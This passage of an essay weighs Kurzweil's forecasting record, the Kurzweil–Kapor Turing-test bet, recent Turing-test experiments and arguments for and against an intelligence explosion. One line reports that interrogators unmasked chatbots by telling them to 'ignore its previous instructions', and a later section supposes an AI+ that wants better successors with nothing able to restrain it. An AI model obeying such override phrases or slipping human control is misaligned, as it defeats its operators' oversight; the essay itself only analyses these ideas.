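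He recruited assessors on Less Wrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI, and on a Reddit page about the future. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, making 531 judgements in total. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, chose which statements to judge and made 204 judgements.

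Armstrong published his instructions to the assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). A prediction for 2009 counted if it had come true by 2011. Trivial predictions got full credit, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as true. But the assessors were not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have taken it to mean, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it.

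In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, this time split into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 sent in ratings, making 3,078 judgements in total. The 2019 shares below come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Who marked them | Target year | Statements | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly false |
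|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil "remains an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems about right for 2009. Many of the predictions were quite specific, and a forecaster who gets 30 or 40% of them right over ten years has done well. It is hard to say how well, because nobody has a good figure for what chance or an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the 1999 book as one of five case studies.

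The volunteers were few and self-selected. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that some might have marked a prediction false because they had never heard of the product that fulfilled it, which could explain some of the gap between 42% and 86%. Lateness explains very little of the gap, because Armstrong had already allowed two extra years and Kurzweil would still have 78% without his 12 late predictions. Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the wording of the predictions.

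The disagreement is also about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions for 2009 and marked 102 of them as right, so the same forecasts have been counted as 108, 147 and 172 predictions. He wrote, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks even though the intelligent roads were the only interesting part of the forecast.

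### A dozen computers, and other close calls

Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. In 2009 every ordinary laptop still had one, but he marked the prediction correct because MP3 players, cameras and games consoles are portable computers too. He added that the full passage was about devices that make phone calls, browse the Web, monitor the body and give directions, but this weakens his case, since most MP3 players did none of those things. Ten years later, touchscreen phones had clearly made the prediction true.

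He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he rated this prediction "essentially correct". To get close to a dozen, he imagined someone at a desk and counted the phone, camera and headset in their pockets, along with the notebook computer and the printer. Processors were starting to come with two, four or eight cores, so he also counted each core as a computer. Few readers in 1999 would have understood the prediction to include a printer or to count each core separately.

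Kurzweil predicted that phones that translate speech would be "commonly used" by 2009. He says none were on sale as late as June of that year, but translation apps had become popular by December. The Long Now Foundation, which keeps a public register of long-term bets, noted that he acknowledged one could quibble about "common". A strict judge would call the prediction false for 2009 and true some years later.

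Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said that he was off by a few years. At the end of 2010 the fastest machine in the world was China's Tianhe-1A, and IBM was building one nearly eight times as fast, which reached Kurzweil's figure in 2012. Both descriptions are fair, because Kurzweil measures the error in years and his critics measure it in speed. If speed doubles every year, a forecast that is three years early is also too high by a factor of eight.

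Kurzweil had no such trend to rely on when he forecast the economy. He predicted that by 2009 computing would have brought continued economic expansion, with falling prices spreading to nearly every sector. The New Atlantis singled out this forecast, drawing on a review by Alex Knapp in Forbes that found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. In 2009 the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s. Consumer prices did dip that year, but mainly because oil had become cheaper.

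### What he tends to get right

Kurzweil's most accurate predictions are about what software and small computers can do. For 2019 he predicted machine translation in ordinary conversation and live captions on glasses. Both existed by then, though few people wore the glasses. He also predicted that neural networks would be widely used, when most AI researchers had little interest in them. One reader, who had also graded his earlier predictions, thought Kurzweil's forecasts about software were generally much better than those about hardware and biology, which he expected to change far more than they did. In his 1999 book, for example, he predicted that carbon-nanotube circuits would be in common use by 2019.

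His worst predictions are about bodies and the senses. The 2020 assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual presence or virtual touch, and they marked all five false. He predicted that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images so good that you could not tell whether the other person was in the room, and that people would often prefer sex through a simulated touch environment even when their partner was nearby.

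Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions involved technology that was invented but not widely adopted. He expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. The technology was ready, but people preferred to meet in person, and the assessors counted both predictions against him. A few months later both came true for a while, but because of the pandemic rather than accelerating returns.

Some of his social predictions fared well. The two statements that the assessors rated most accurate for 2019 were that there would still be a human underclass, and that privacy would still be a major political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption, with databases recording almost everything people do. In both cases he predicted that an existing problem would persist.

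Some of his defenders think Kurzweil is basically right but about ten years early. Others suggest that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case most of his 2019 predictions should come true by 2039. A few of his predictions look more accurate now than when they came due. He marked "warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices" as true for 2009 because of American drones over Afghanistan and Pakistan, which was a stretch, but the prediction looks much better in light of the war in Ukraine. But no single delay fits the whole list. Nanotube computers and convincing virtual touch still look distant, while the prediction that seemed wildest in 1999 may be nearly on time.

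### The bet on 2029

That prediction is human-level AI by 2029, and no one can judge it without first defining "human-level". Kurzweil's descriptions range from holding a text conversation to doing everything a person can do, and second-hand accounts add to the confusion. In *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics column that a Croatian newspaper reprinted in November 2026, Orf (2026) says that in 1999 Kurzweil tied AGI to machines capable of a trillion operations a second. Graphics cards for home computers passed that speed in about 2008, and Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is about 10,000 times higher.

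The bet with Mitch Kapor is the only version of the prediction with a committee to oversee it. In 2002 the two men put up $20,000, which will go to a charity the winner chooses. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the committee has three members: Kurzweil and Kapor, or their stand-ins, and a third person they choose whose position is between theirs. The committee runs the test and picks three human judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know.

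Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer has to do two things to pass:

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

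Kurzweil wins if a computer does this before the end of 2029. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the machine has to win. That could matter if the result is close, because even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would lose some trials by chance.

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, reads the test as requiring a computer to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil took him to mean that a computer would need centuries to pass, if one ever did. In Kurzweil's film about his ideas, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would collect the money in that case, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". He made the same allowance for his predictions for 2009. It is more reasonable over thirty years than over ten, provided that his opponents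 really did say centuries.

### Have machines already passed?

Jones and Bergen (2026) report the strongest experiment so far in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games, each limited to five minutes. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, in 73% of its games.

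It did this only when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that role it won 36% of its games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, won 23%, which suggests the interrogators were not very rigorous. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they usually explained their verdicts by style or by how the conversation flowed. They did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

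Five minutes split between two conversations is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which everyone had to continue for fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators picked as the human in 59% of games. GPT-5 still passed, but by a smaller margin, and it is unclear whether the extra time or the change of model made the difference.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reported in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). They set no time limit and followed Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. Turing had proposed comparing the machine's success with that of a man pretending to be a woman, so they ran 37 games with a computer and 37 with a man. Interrogators identified the man in 16 games, no better than guessing, and the computer in 36.

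| Machine | Playing a part? | Time limit | Games in which it passed for the human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% | Jones and Bergen |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% | Jones and Bergen |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% | Jones and Bergen |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Yes, a student | None | 3% | Temtsin and colleagues |

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain them. Their data give little support to that explanation, because the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, although with only one mistake in the computer games, an effect would have been hard to detect. Their choice of model more likely explains why their result was different. GPT-4-Turbo was old by August 2026, when they revised the paper, and they had told it to write formally and make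 frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. Jones and Bergen also found that GPT-4o, a model from the same family, did no better than ELIZA when it wasn't given a persona. The New Zealand experiment therefore shows that an older model failed, but not how a current one would do without a time limit.

None of these experiments comes near the terms of the bet. Its two hours are eight times the longest limit that Jones and Bergen allowed, and a committee that includes Kapor is unlikely to pick judges who would spend the time on small talk. Kurzweil has also been strict about what counts as passing. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the claim, posted a transcript to show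 why, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. GPT-4.5 is far more capable than Goostman, but its persona of a shy, slangy young person lowers the judges' expectations in much the same way.

According to UC San Diego, Jones thinks people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. He and Bergen also write that their result raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

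### Why 2029 stopped sounding absurd

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that human-level AI would arrive in thirty years. He says that Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss the prediction, and that the attendees thought it would take a hundred years. Turing had also said, in 1952, that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed his test.

For most of the time since 1999, the evidence favoured cautious forecasters. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges. Then language models became able to converse on almost any subject. People who had put human-level AI a century away because no program could do this had to reconsider, whether or not they believed in a law of accelerating returns.

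Many forecasters have come to expect Kurzweil to win his bet with Kapor. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is about that bet, and by late 2025 its 525 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85%. The bet only tests conversation, though, so a machine could pass without being able to run a company or repair a boiler.

The expected date of AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there argue that today's language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was too late. Temtsin and colleagues, who think a properly run Turing test could help decide whether a system is AGI, decline to guess how long it will be before a system passes one. On Kurzweil's broadest definition, 2029 is still a bold forecast.

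If Kurzweil turns out to be right on a definition that most people accept, he will deserve a great deal of credit, because he named the year three decades ahead, when most experts thought it far too early. But his reasons for the date have held up less well. The software did not come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, and the hardware is years behind his forecast, so a correct date would not be evidence for his reasoning.

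Other theories also allow human-level AI by 2029. Someone who follows Good, or who thinks computing sped up only once, could accept that date without expecting further acceleration.

Even if Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 clearly came true, that would be little evidence for his prediction for 2045. The later one depends on medical nanobots, a working link between the neocortex and the cloud, and millions of people willing to have one. His record is worst on predictions like these, about bodies, new hardware and adoption. His best reply is that human-level machines would do the research far faster than people can, so past delays would no longer be a guide to future progress.

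## Could self-improving AI bring the discontinuity?

Computing has not kept speeding up as Kurzweil's law requires, but a discontinuity could come about in another way. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Chalmers turned Good's idea into a step-by-step argument in a 2010 paper, and later replied to a symposium of 26 contributions on it.

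### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Within centuries, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
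3. Once AI+ exists, it will take only decades more to reach AI++.
4. Superintelligence is therefore coming, within centuries or a little later.

Chalmers qualifies every step, including the conclusion, with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

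Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine whose parts obey laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can answer that something non-physical drives the brain, or that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for either but does not consider the matter closed. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour to deal with the objection that a machine might only appear to think. A machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

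The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having a baby creates a human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve that method to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary mind is still an ordinary mind. But if the first AI comes from a program that learns, researchers can improve the learning method or let the program learn for longer. Chalmers thinks AI is likely to come from an extendible method, or else to help people find one.

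The third premise is Good's idea that each machine can design a better one. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough.

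After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no reasons for his premises. Chalmers's paper defines the terms and gives reasons for the premises. Many people also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can go up by 10%, and the paper includes a version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of intelligence. In this version, if a particular ability, such as programming, makes its owner better at creating systems with more of the same ability, that ability will explode. Other abilities, such as doing science, will explode too if they increase along with it, or if good programmers can build systems that have them. Chalmers says it is an open question which abilities increase together, and he finds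 it easier to believe that scientific ability would increase this way than that happiness would.

### What the argument does without

Like Good's original argument, these premises do not depend on any historical trend. Someone who thinks Kurzweil chose his milestones badly, or that computing sped up only once, can still accept Chalmers's conclusion. Even the end of Moore's law would not refute it, because machines could become more intelligent without becoming faster. Chalmers calls a runaway increase in speed a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, though the two would reinforce each other.

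He is rather sceptical of Kurzweil's methods. He thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right software, so hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive, and he suspects that most neuroscientists find Kurzweil's timetable for simulating the brain too optimistic. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

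The argument also supports less than Kurzweil claims. Prinz (2013), commenting on the paper, noted that on Chalmers's time scales superintelligence would not come within the lifetime of anyone alive, unless people found ways to live much longer. Nor does the argument give a special role to people who merge with their machines. Chalmers expects brain enhancement to be at best the first stage of an explosion, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's design may limit what additions can do. Eventually either the enhanced mind would give up its biological core, or machines without one would overtake it. Kurzweil, too, expects the machine part of the mind to dominate, but he expects it to remain part of us.

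### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* explains their argument, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed in time.

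Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each step takes more work. Understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", they wrote in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Discoveries such as neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, had come at irregular intervals rather than along a curve. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* cites their comparison with birds, in which a complete anatomical diagram isn't enough to simulate flight because you also need to know how the parts work together.

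Allen and Greaves also attacked the law of accelerating returns, saying that it is not a law of physics and that such "laws" can stop holding. In his reply, excerpted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil said Allen had confused one paradigm, which does end, with the overall trend, which continues under the next one. He also repeated his comparison with the laws of gases. Allen and Greaves had a point, because the trend in computing has continued since 2011 but without the ever-shorter doubling times that the law predicts.

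Kurzweil used his argument from the short genome against the idea that every neural circuit is unique. Describing the circuits separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, he said, far more than the genome holds. He concluded that the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must come from a much smaller number of repeating patterns, including perhaps a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex. He wanted to find out how the brain's modules process information and use their methods in AI, and said he had never proposed to copy a brain blindly. The blogger was not persuaded, and thought Kurzweil was assuming that every future problem would be solved because past ones had been.

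Kurzweil agreed that experience adds a great deal of information to the brain's initial design. He said the same is true of AI systems, and he was right in a way that neither side emphasized at the time. Companies built today's language models from scratch, the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, and most of the information in the models came from text. The engineers did not need to understand the brain, and they still don't understand very well how their own models work.

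The complexity brake on neuroscience therefore did little to slow AI. AI Impacts had already pointed out that Allen and Greaves called progress slow and the remaining distance great without measuring either, so nobody could tell whether researchers would get there by 2045.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued on similar grounds in a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible. He wrote that we had no idea how to begin building it, partly because we understood our own minds so poorly. His argument adds little to Allen and Greaves's, and the success of language models has weakened both in the same way. Floridi also thought that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from more urgent problems, which may be true but doesn't make an intelligence explosion less likely.

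### Faster dogs and cleverer designers

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh attacked the intelligence explosion more directly. He accepted Chalmers's first two premises, since he expected superhuman machines within thirty or forty years, but he doubted the third.

Walsh's first argument is that speed is not intelligence. Borrowing from Vinge, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Pinker pointed to the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood, which people could imagine but never got, and said that processing power "is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem. Pinker's examples are a fair warning against trusting a vivid picture of the future, but Good and Chalmers do not argue from vivid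 pictures. His remark about processing power is a good reply to anyone who thinks fast chips are enough, but Kurzweil himself says they aren't, and Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. Speed matters more once the machine can do research, because a thousand years of a competent engineer's work is worth a great deal even if the engineer never gets cleverer.

Walsh asks why the human level should be a tipping point. Intelligence runs from cockroach to mouse to human, and Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we thought. The usual answer is that humans are the only animals clever enough to design new intelligences. Walsh thinks this assumes what it is supposed to prove, since we may be clever enough to build a superhuman machine but not one that can start a runaway. That is a fair criticism of people who treat the human level as special in itself. Chalmers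 partly answers it by allowing that the process might start below the human level, with a system that is poor at most things but good at improving itself, because the process depends on how well the system can design its successor.

Walsh considers it one of his strongest arguments that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn tasks. Humans find it much easier to improve their French than their ability to learn. Similarly, a program that learns to recognise speech does not thereby discover a better learning algorithm, and as of 2016 people had made every improvement to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

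This argument has lost some of its force. Ord lists cases in which AI has already contributed to the methods behind AI, including a 2016 system that found better ways to train neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in such networks. He calls these minor examples of partial automation, and people still chose the problems. But AI research consists largely of writing programs, running experiments and having ideas, and current models do at least the first two. Once a system can do AI research, being good at its task is no longer separate from being good at improving AI.

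Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have a limit, as other things do. Nothing travels faster than light, and a primate's brain size seems to limit how many stable relationships it can maintain, which for humans is somewhere between 100 and 250. Walsh sees little reason to think the limit on intelligence must be far above us, while Chalmers finds it hard to believe that evolution happened to stop near the top. Computers also face problems that they cannot solve at all, and others whose difficulty grows so fast that even exponential improvement will not catch up. But these limits apply to humans too, and have not prevented us from building better computers.

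Ord's treatment of limits is more useful to a sceptic, because he distinguishes several that could stop an explosion before it reaches the highest possible intelligence. Silicon chips may be far below what physics allows, neural networks may be far below the best possible algorithms, and there may be too little data to learn some skills. The first system in the series may also have a flaw that all its successors share. So a real intelligence explosion could stop well short of the godlike minds in many accounts of the singularity.

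### When each round brings less than the last

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural threat to his argument. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor might build a successor only 5% more intelligent than itself, which would then manage only 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising forever but never get more than about 21% above where it began.

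Walsh gives a similar example, in which each improvement is half as large as the one before and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. That limit assumes that the first improvement is half the starting level. When improvements halve like this, the total gain is twice the first one, so a proof that growth has a limit doesn't show that it will stop soon. If the first improvement made the system ten times as intelligent, for example, the limit would be 19 times the starting level.

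The technologist Ramez Naam tried to estimate how quickly the returns would fall. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A human team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. With twice the ability, the AI can handle a design problem twice as hard, but that buys an increase in intelligence of only √2, or about 40%. The next AI is 40% better at design than the last, which buys 19%. The steps shrink towards nothing, and the first AI's intelligence doubles overall. (In an earlier version of the post, which Gwern quotes, the successor was only 70% as intelligent as its designer. That can't be right, because the humans had already built something better than themselves.)

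Naam says there is no takeoff unless the difficulty rises linearly, or very nearly so. His reasoning can be extended to other powers:

| Difficulty rises with intelligence to the power of | First redesign | Second redesign | Total gain after the first AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 8% | 1.4 times |
| 2 (Naam's example) | 41% | 19% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 59% | 36% | 4 times |
| 1.25 | 74% | 56% | 16 times |
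| 1.1 | 88% | 77% | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | No limit |

The result depends almost entirely on the power, which nobody has measured. With a power of 1.1, the returns diminish in every round, but the system still ends up a thousand times as intelligent as the first AI.

Naam's calculation also leaves out how much work goes into each design. Once an AI exists, its owners can run many copies of it if they have the chips and electricity, so the effort can grow even if each mind is only slightly better than the last. Chalmers argues that modest gains in intelligence combined with large gains in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. He also suspects that returns could increase, because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they build. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed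 nothing important. This is weak evidence, since many people as clever as Turing haven't produced an important design.

### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have measured something close to the complexity brake. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Moore's law held steady for decades, but doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s.

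Thorstad uses findings of this kind against the singularity hypothesis, which he argues rests on unsupported assumptions about growth. If each advance requires more research than the last, self-improvement should slow down, and some parts of the process may hold up all the others. He believes that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has provided it. He is right about the evidence, at least as it stood when Chalmers wrote. Chalmers claims only "some plausibility" for the proportionality thesis.

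Whether Bloom's figures count against an explosion is less clear. Growth economists often use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which Ord sets out as follows:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology improves. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology then grows more slowly than exponentially.

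Now suppose that machines do the research, and that a technology twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much of it. If C is the amount of computing, L becomes C × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Growth speeds up by itself if λ is greater than β. This can happen even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of artificial researchers grows quickly enough to make up for it.

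Bloom's figures allow a rough estimate for chips. Transistor density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which makes about 21 doublings, while research increased 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore went with about five doublings of density, which makes β about a fifth of λ. If λ is 1, the exponent in the second equation is 1.8, well above 1, the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth. An explosion would then be possible if machines could take over the research, even though the same figures show ideas getting harder to find.

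That condition is doubtful. Making better chips also requires factories that cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and a denser chip does not speed up its designers in exact proportion. Semiconductors are also an unusually favourable case, as few other technologies have improved so much for so little extra research. But Thorstad's appeal to rising research effort does not rule out an explosion, which depends on whether artificial researchers multiply faster than the problems get harder.

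### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with human staff supervising the work. The figure is self-reported, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. In a September system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. That finding is self-reported too, but a company that wanted to impress investors would have little reason to invent it.

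The two statements are consistent. Suppose the 26% is a share of the labour, and that Claude did its part instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed. The whole would then take 74% as long as before, so progress would be about 35% faster, far short of double. Claude might also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, but the example shows why a machine can take over a large share of a job before the job goes much faster.

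In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group of economists and AI researchers (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more people or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their models show that Good went too far in writing that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. Even full automation of research is not enough if ideas quickly become harder to find or something else runs short.

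In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the two elasticities, then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

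They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI built from many tests of AI models. They calculate that each point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. The productivity gains that AI engineers report suggest about 9% per point since coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) came into use. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15%. On this estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to keep AI progress accelerating without outside help.

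Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They find ample evidence that the 9% has been rising lately, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on what engineers say about their own productivity and the companies keep much of the relevant data private.

One of the inputs, the return to research, shows how much uncertainty there is. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how much the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year, ranging from a factor of 1.5 in small models to a factor of 10 when every kind of improvement is included. No one knows exactly how fast research effort is growing, but staff numbers at leading companies have doubled or tripled each year,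 and the supply of chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If effort triples each year, each doubling of effort brings about 0.4 doublings of efficiency on the lowest estimate and 2.1 on the highest. Self-sustaining acceleration would be much harder to achieve at the lower figure.

AI research could also run into shortages. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. If ideas are easy to come up with but testing them takes a lot of computing, a million brilliant artificial researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. Human judgement could run short too, if AI agents turn out to be bad at choosing research problems.

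Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely to come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to zero, the total only halves, and the spurt ends there. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can improve that use by more than a factor of two.

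An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become superb at improving algorithms, and at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but improve only slowly at work where success is hard to measure. This is an economic model's version of Chalmers's worry about which abilities go together. Ord shares the concern. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems with checkable answers, and he thinks even unlimited computing might leave AI below the human level in other fields. The discontinuity in society that Kurzweil predicts would need broad progress.

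Revenue creates a slower loop. More capable AI earns more, and its owners spend the money on chips and data that make the next AI more capable. In Kurzweil's equations, all the extra acceleration came from rising budgets, but he simply assumed that budgets would rise. Cunningham and colleagues explain where the money might come from. They say this loop is already running inside AI companies and could speed up AI even if the wider economy hardly changed.

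Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, joined others in a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Naam replied to such claims that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. His question is reasonable to ask anyone who says the explosion has begun. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks it could begin in a few years, because a loop too weak to sustain itself would look much the same from outside until it crossed the threshold.

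### Would people let it happen?

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will decide against it. Most people may lose their enthusiasm for AI+ as it gets closer, and governments might forbid it. The machines might refuse to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they see that a more intelligent rival would not be in their interest. But if the first AI+ strongly wanted to create better ones, and nothing else was powerful enough to restrain it, that might be enough to start the explosion.

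When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because another country might then build it first. Ord, who thinks self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous, suggests measures short of a complete ban, such as limiting how much a system's abilities may increase in a month, or requiring pauses when it reaches certain levels. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that politics and regulation could slow the use of such systems considerably, even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. A country that enforced a pause would delay superintelligence without refuting Chalmers's argument, which concludes only what will happen absent defeaters.

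## Could the technology let people escape death?

Kurzweil expects technology to end death from old age, and this promise makes his thesis a rival to religious hope. He expects it to happen in stages, and each has to keep people alive long enough to reach the next:

- in the 2020s, better medicine and careful habits slow ageing;
- around 2032, medicine begins to add at least a year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, the point known as longevity escape velocity;
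- in the 2030s, nanobots repair the body from inside and link the brain to the cloud;
- by the 2040s, most of a person's mind runs on machines, and a copy of it can outlast the body.

Researchers can test Kurzweil's claims about medicine against death statistics. Whether a copy of someone's mind would be that person is a philosophical question, and Kurzweil himself has raised one of the best objections to the idea that it would be.

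### The arithmetic of escape velocity

The phrase goes back at least to *Escape Velocity*, by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004). He agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass that a modest success in extending life would spur scientists on to much larger ones.

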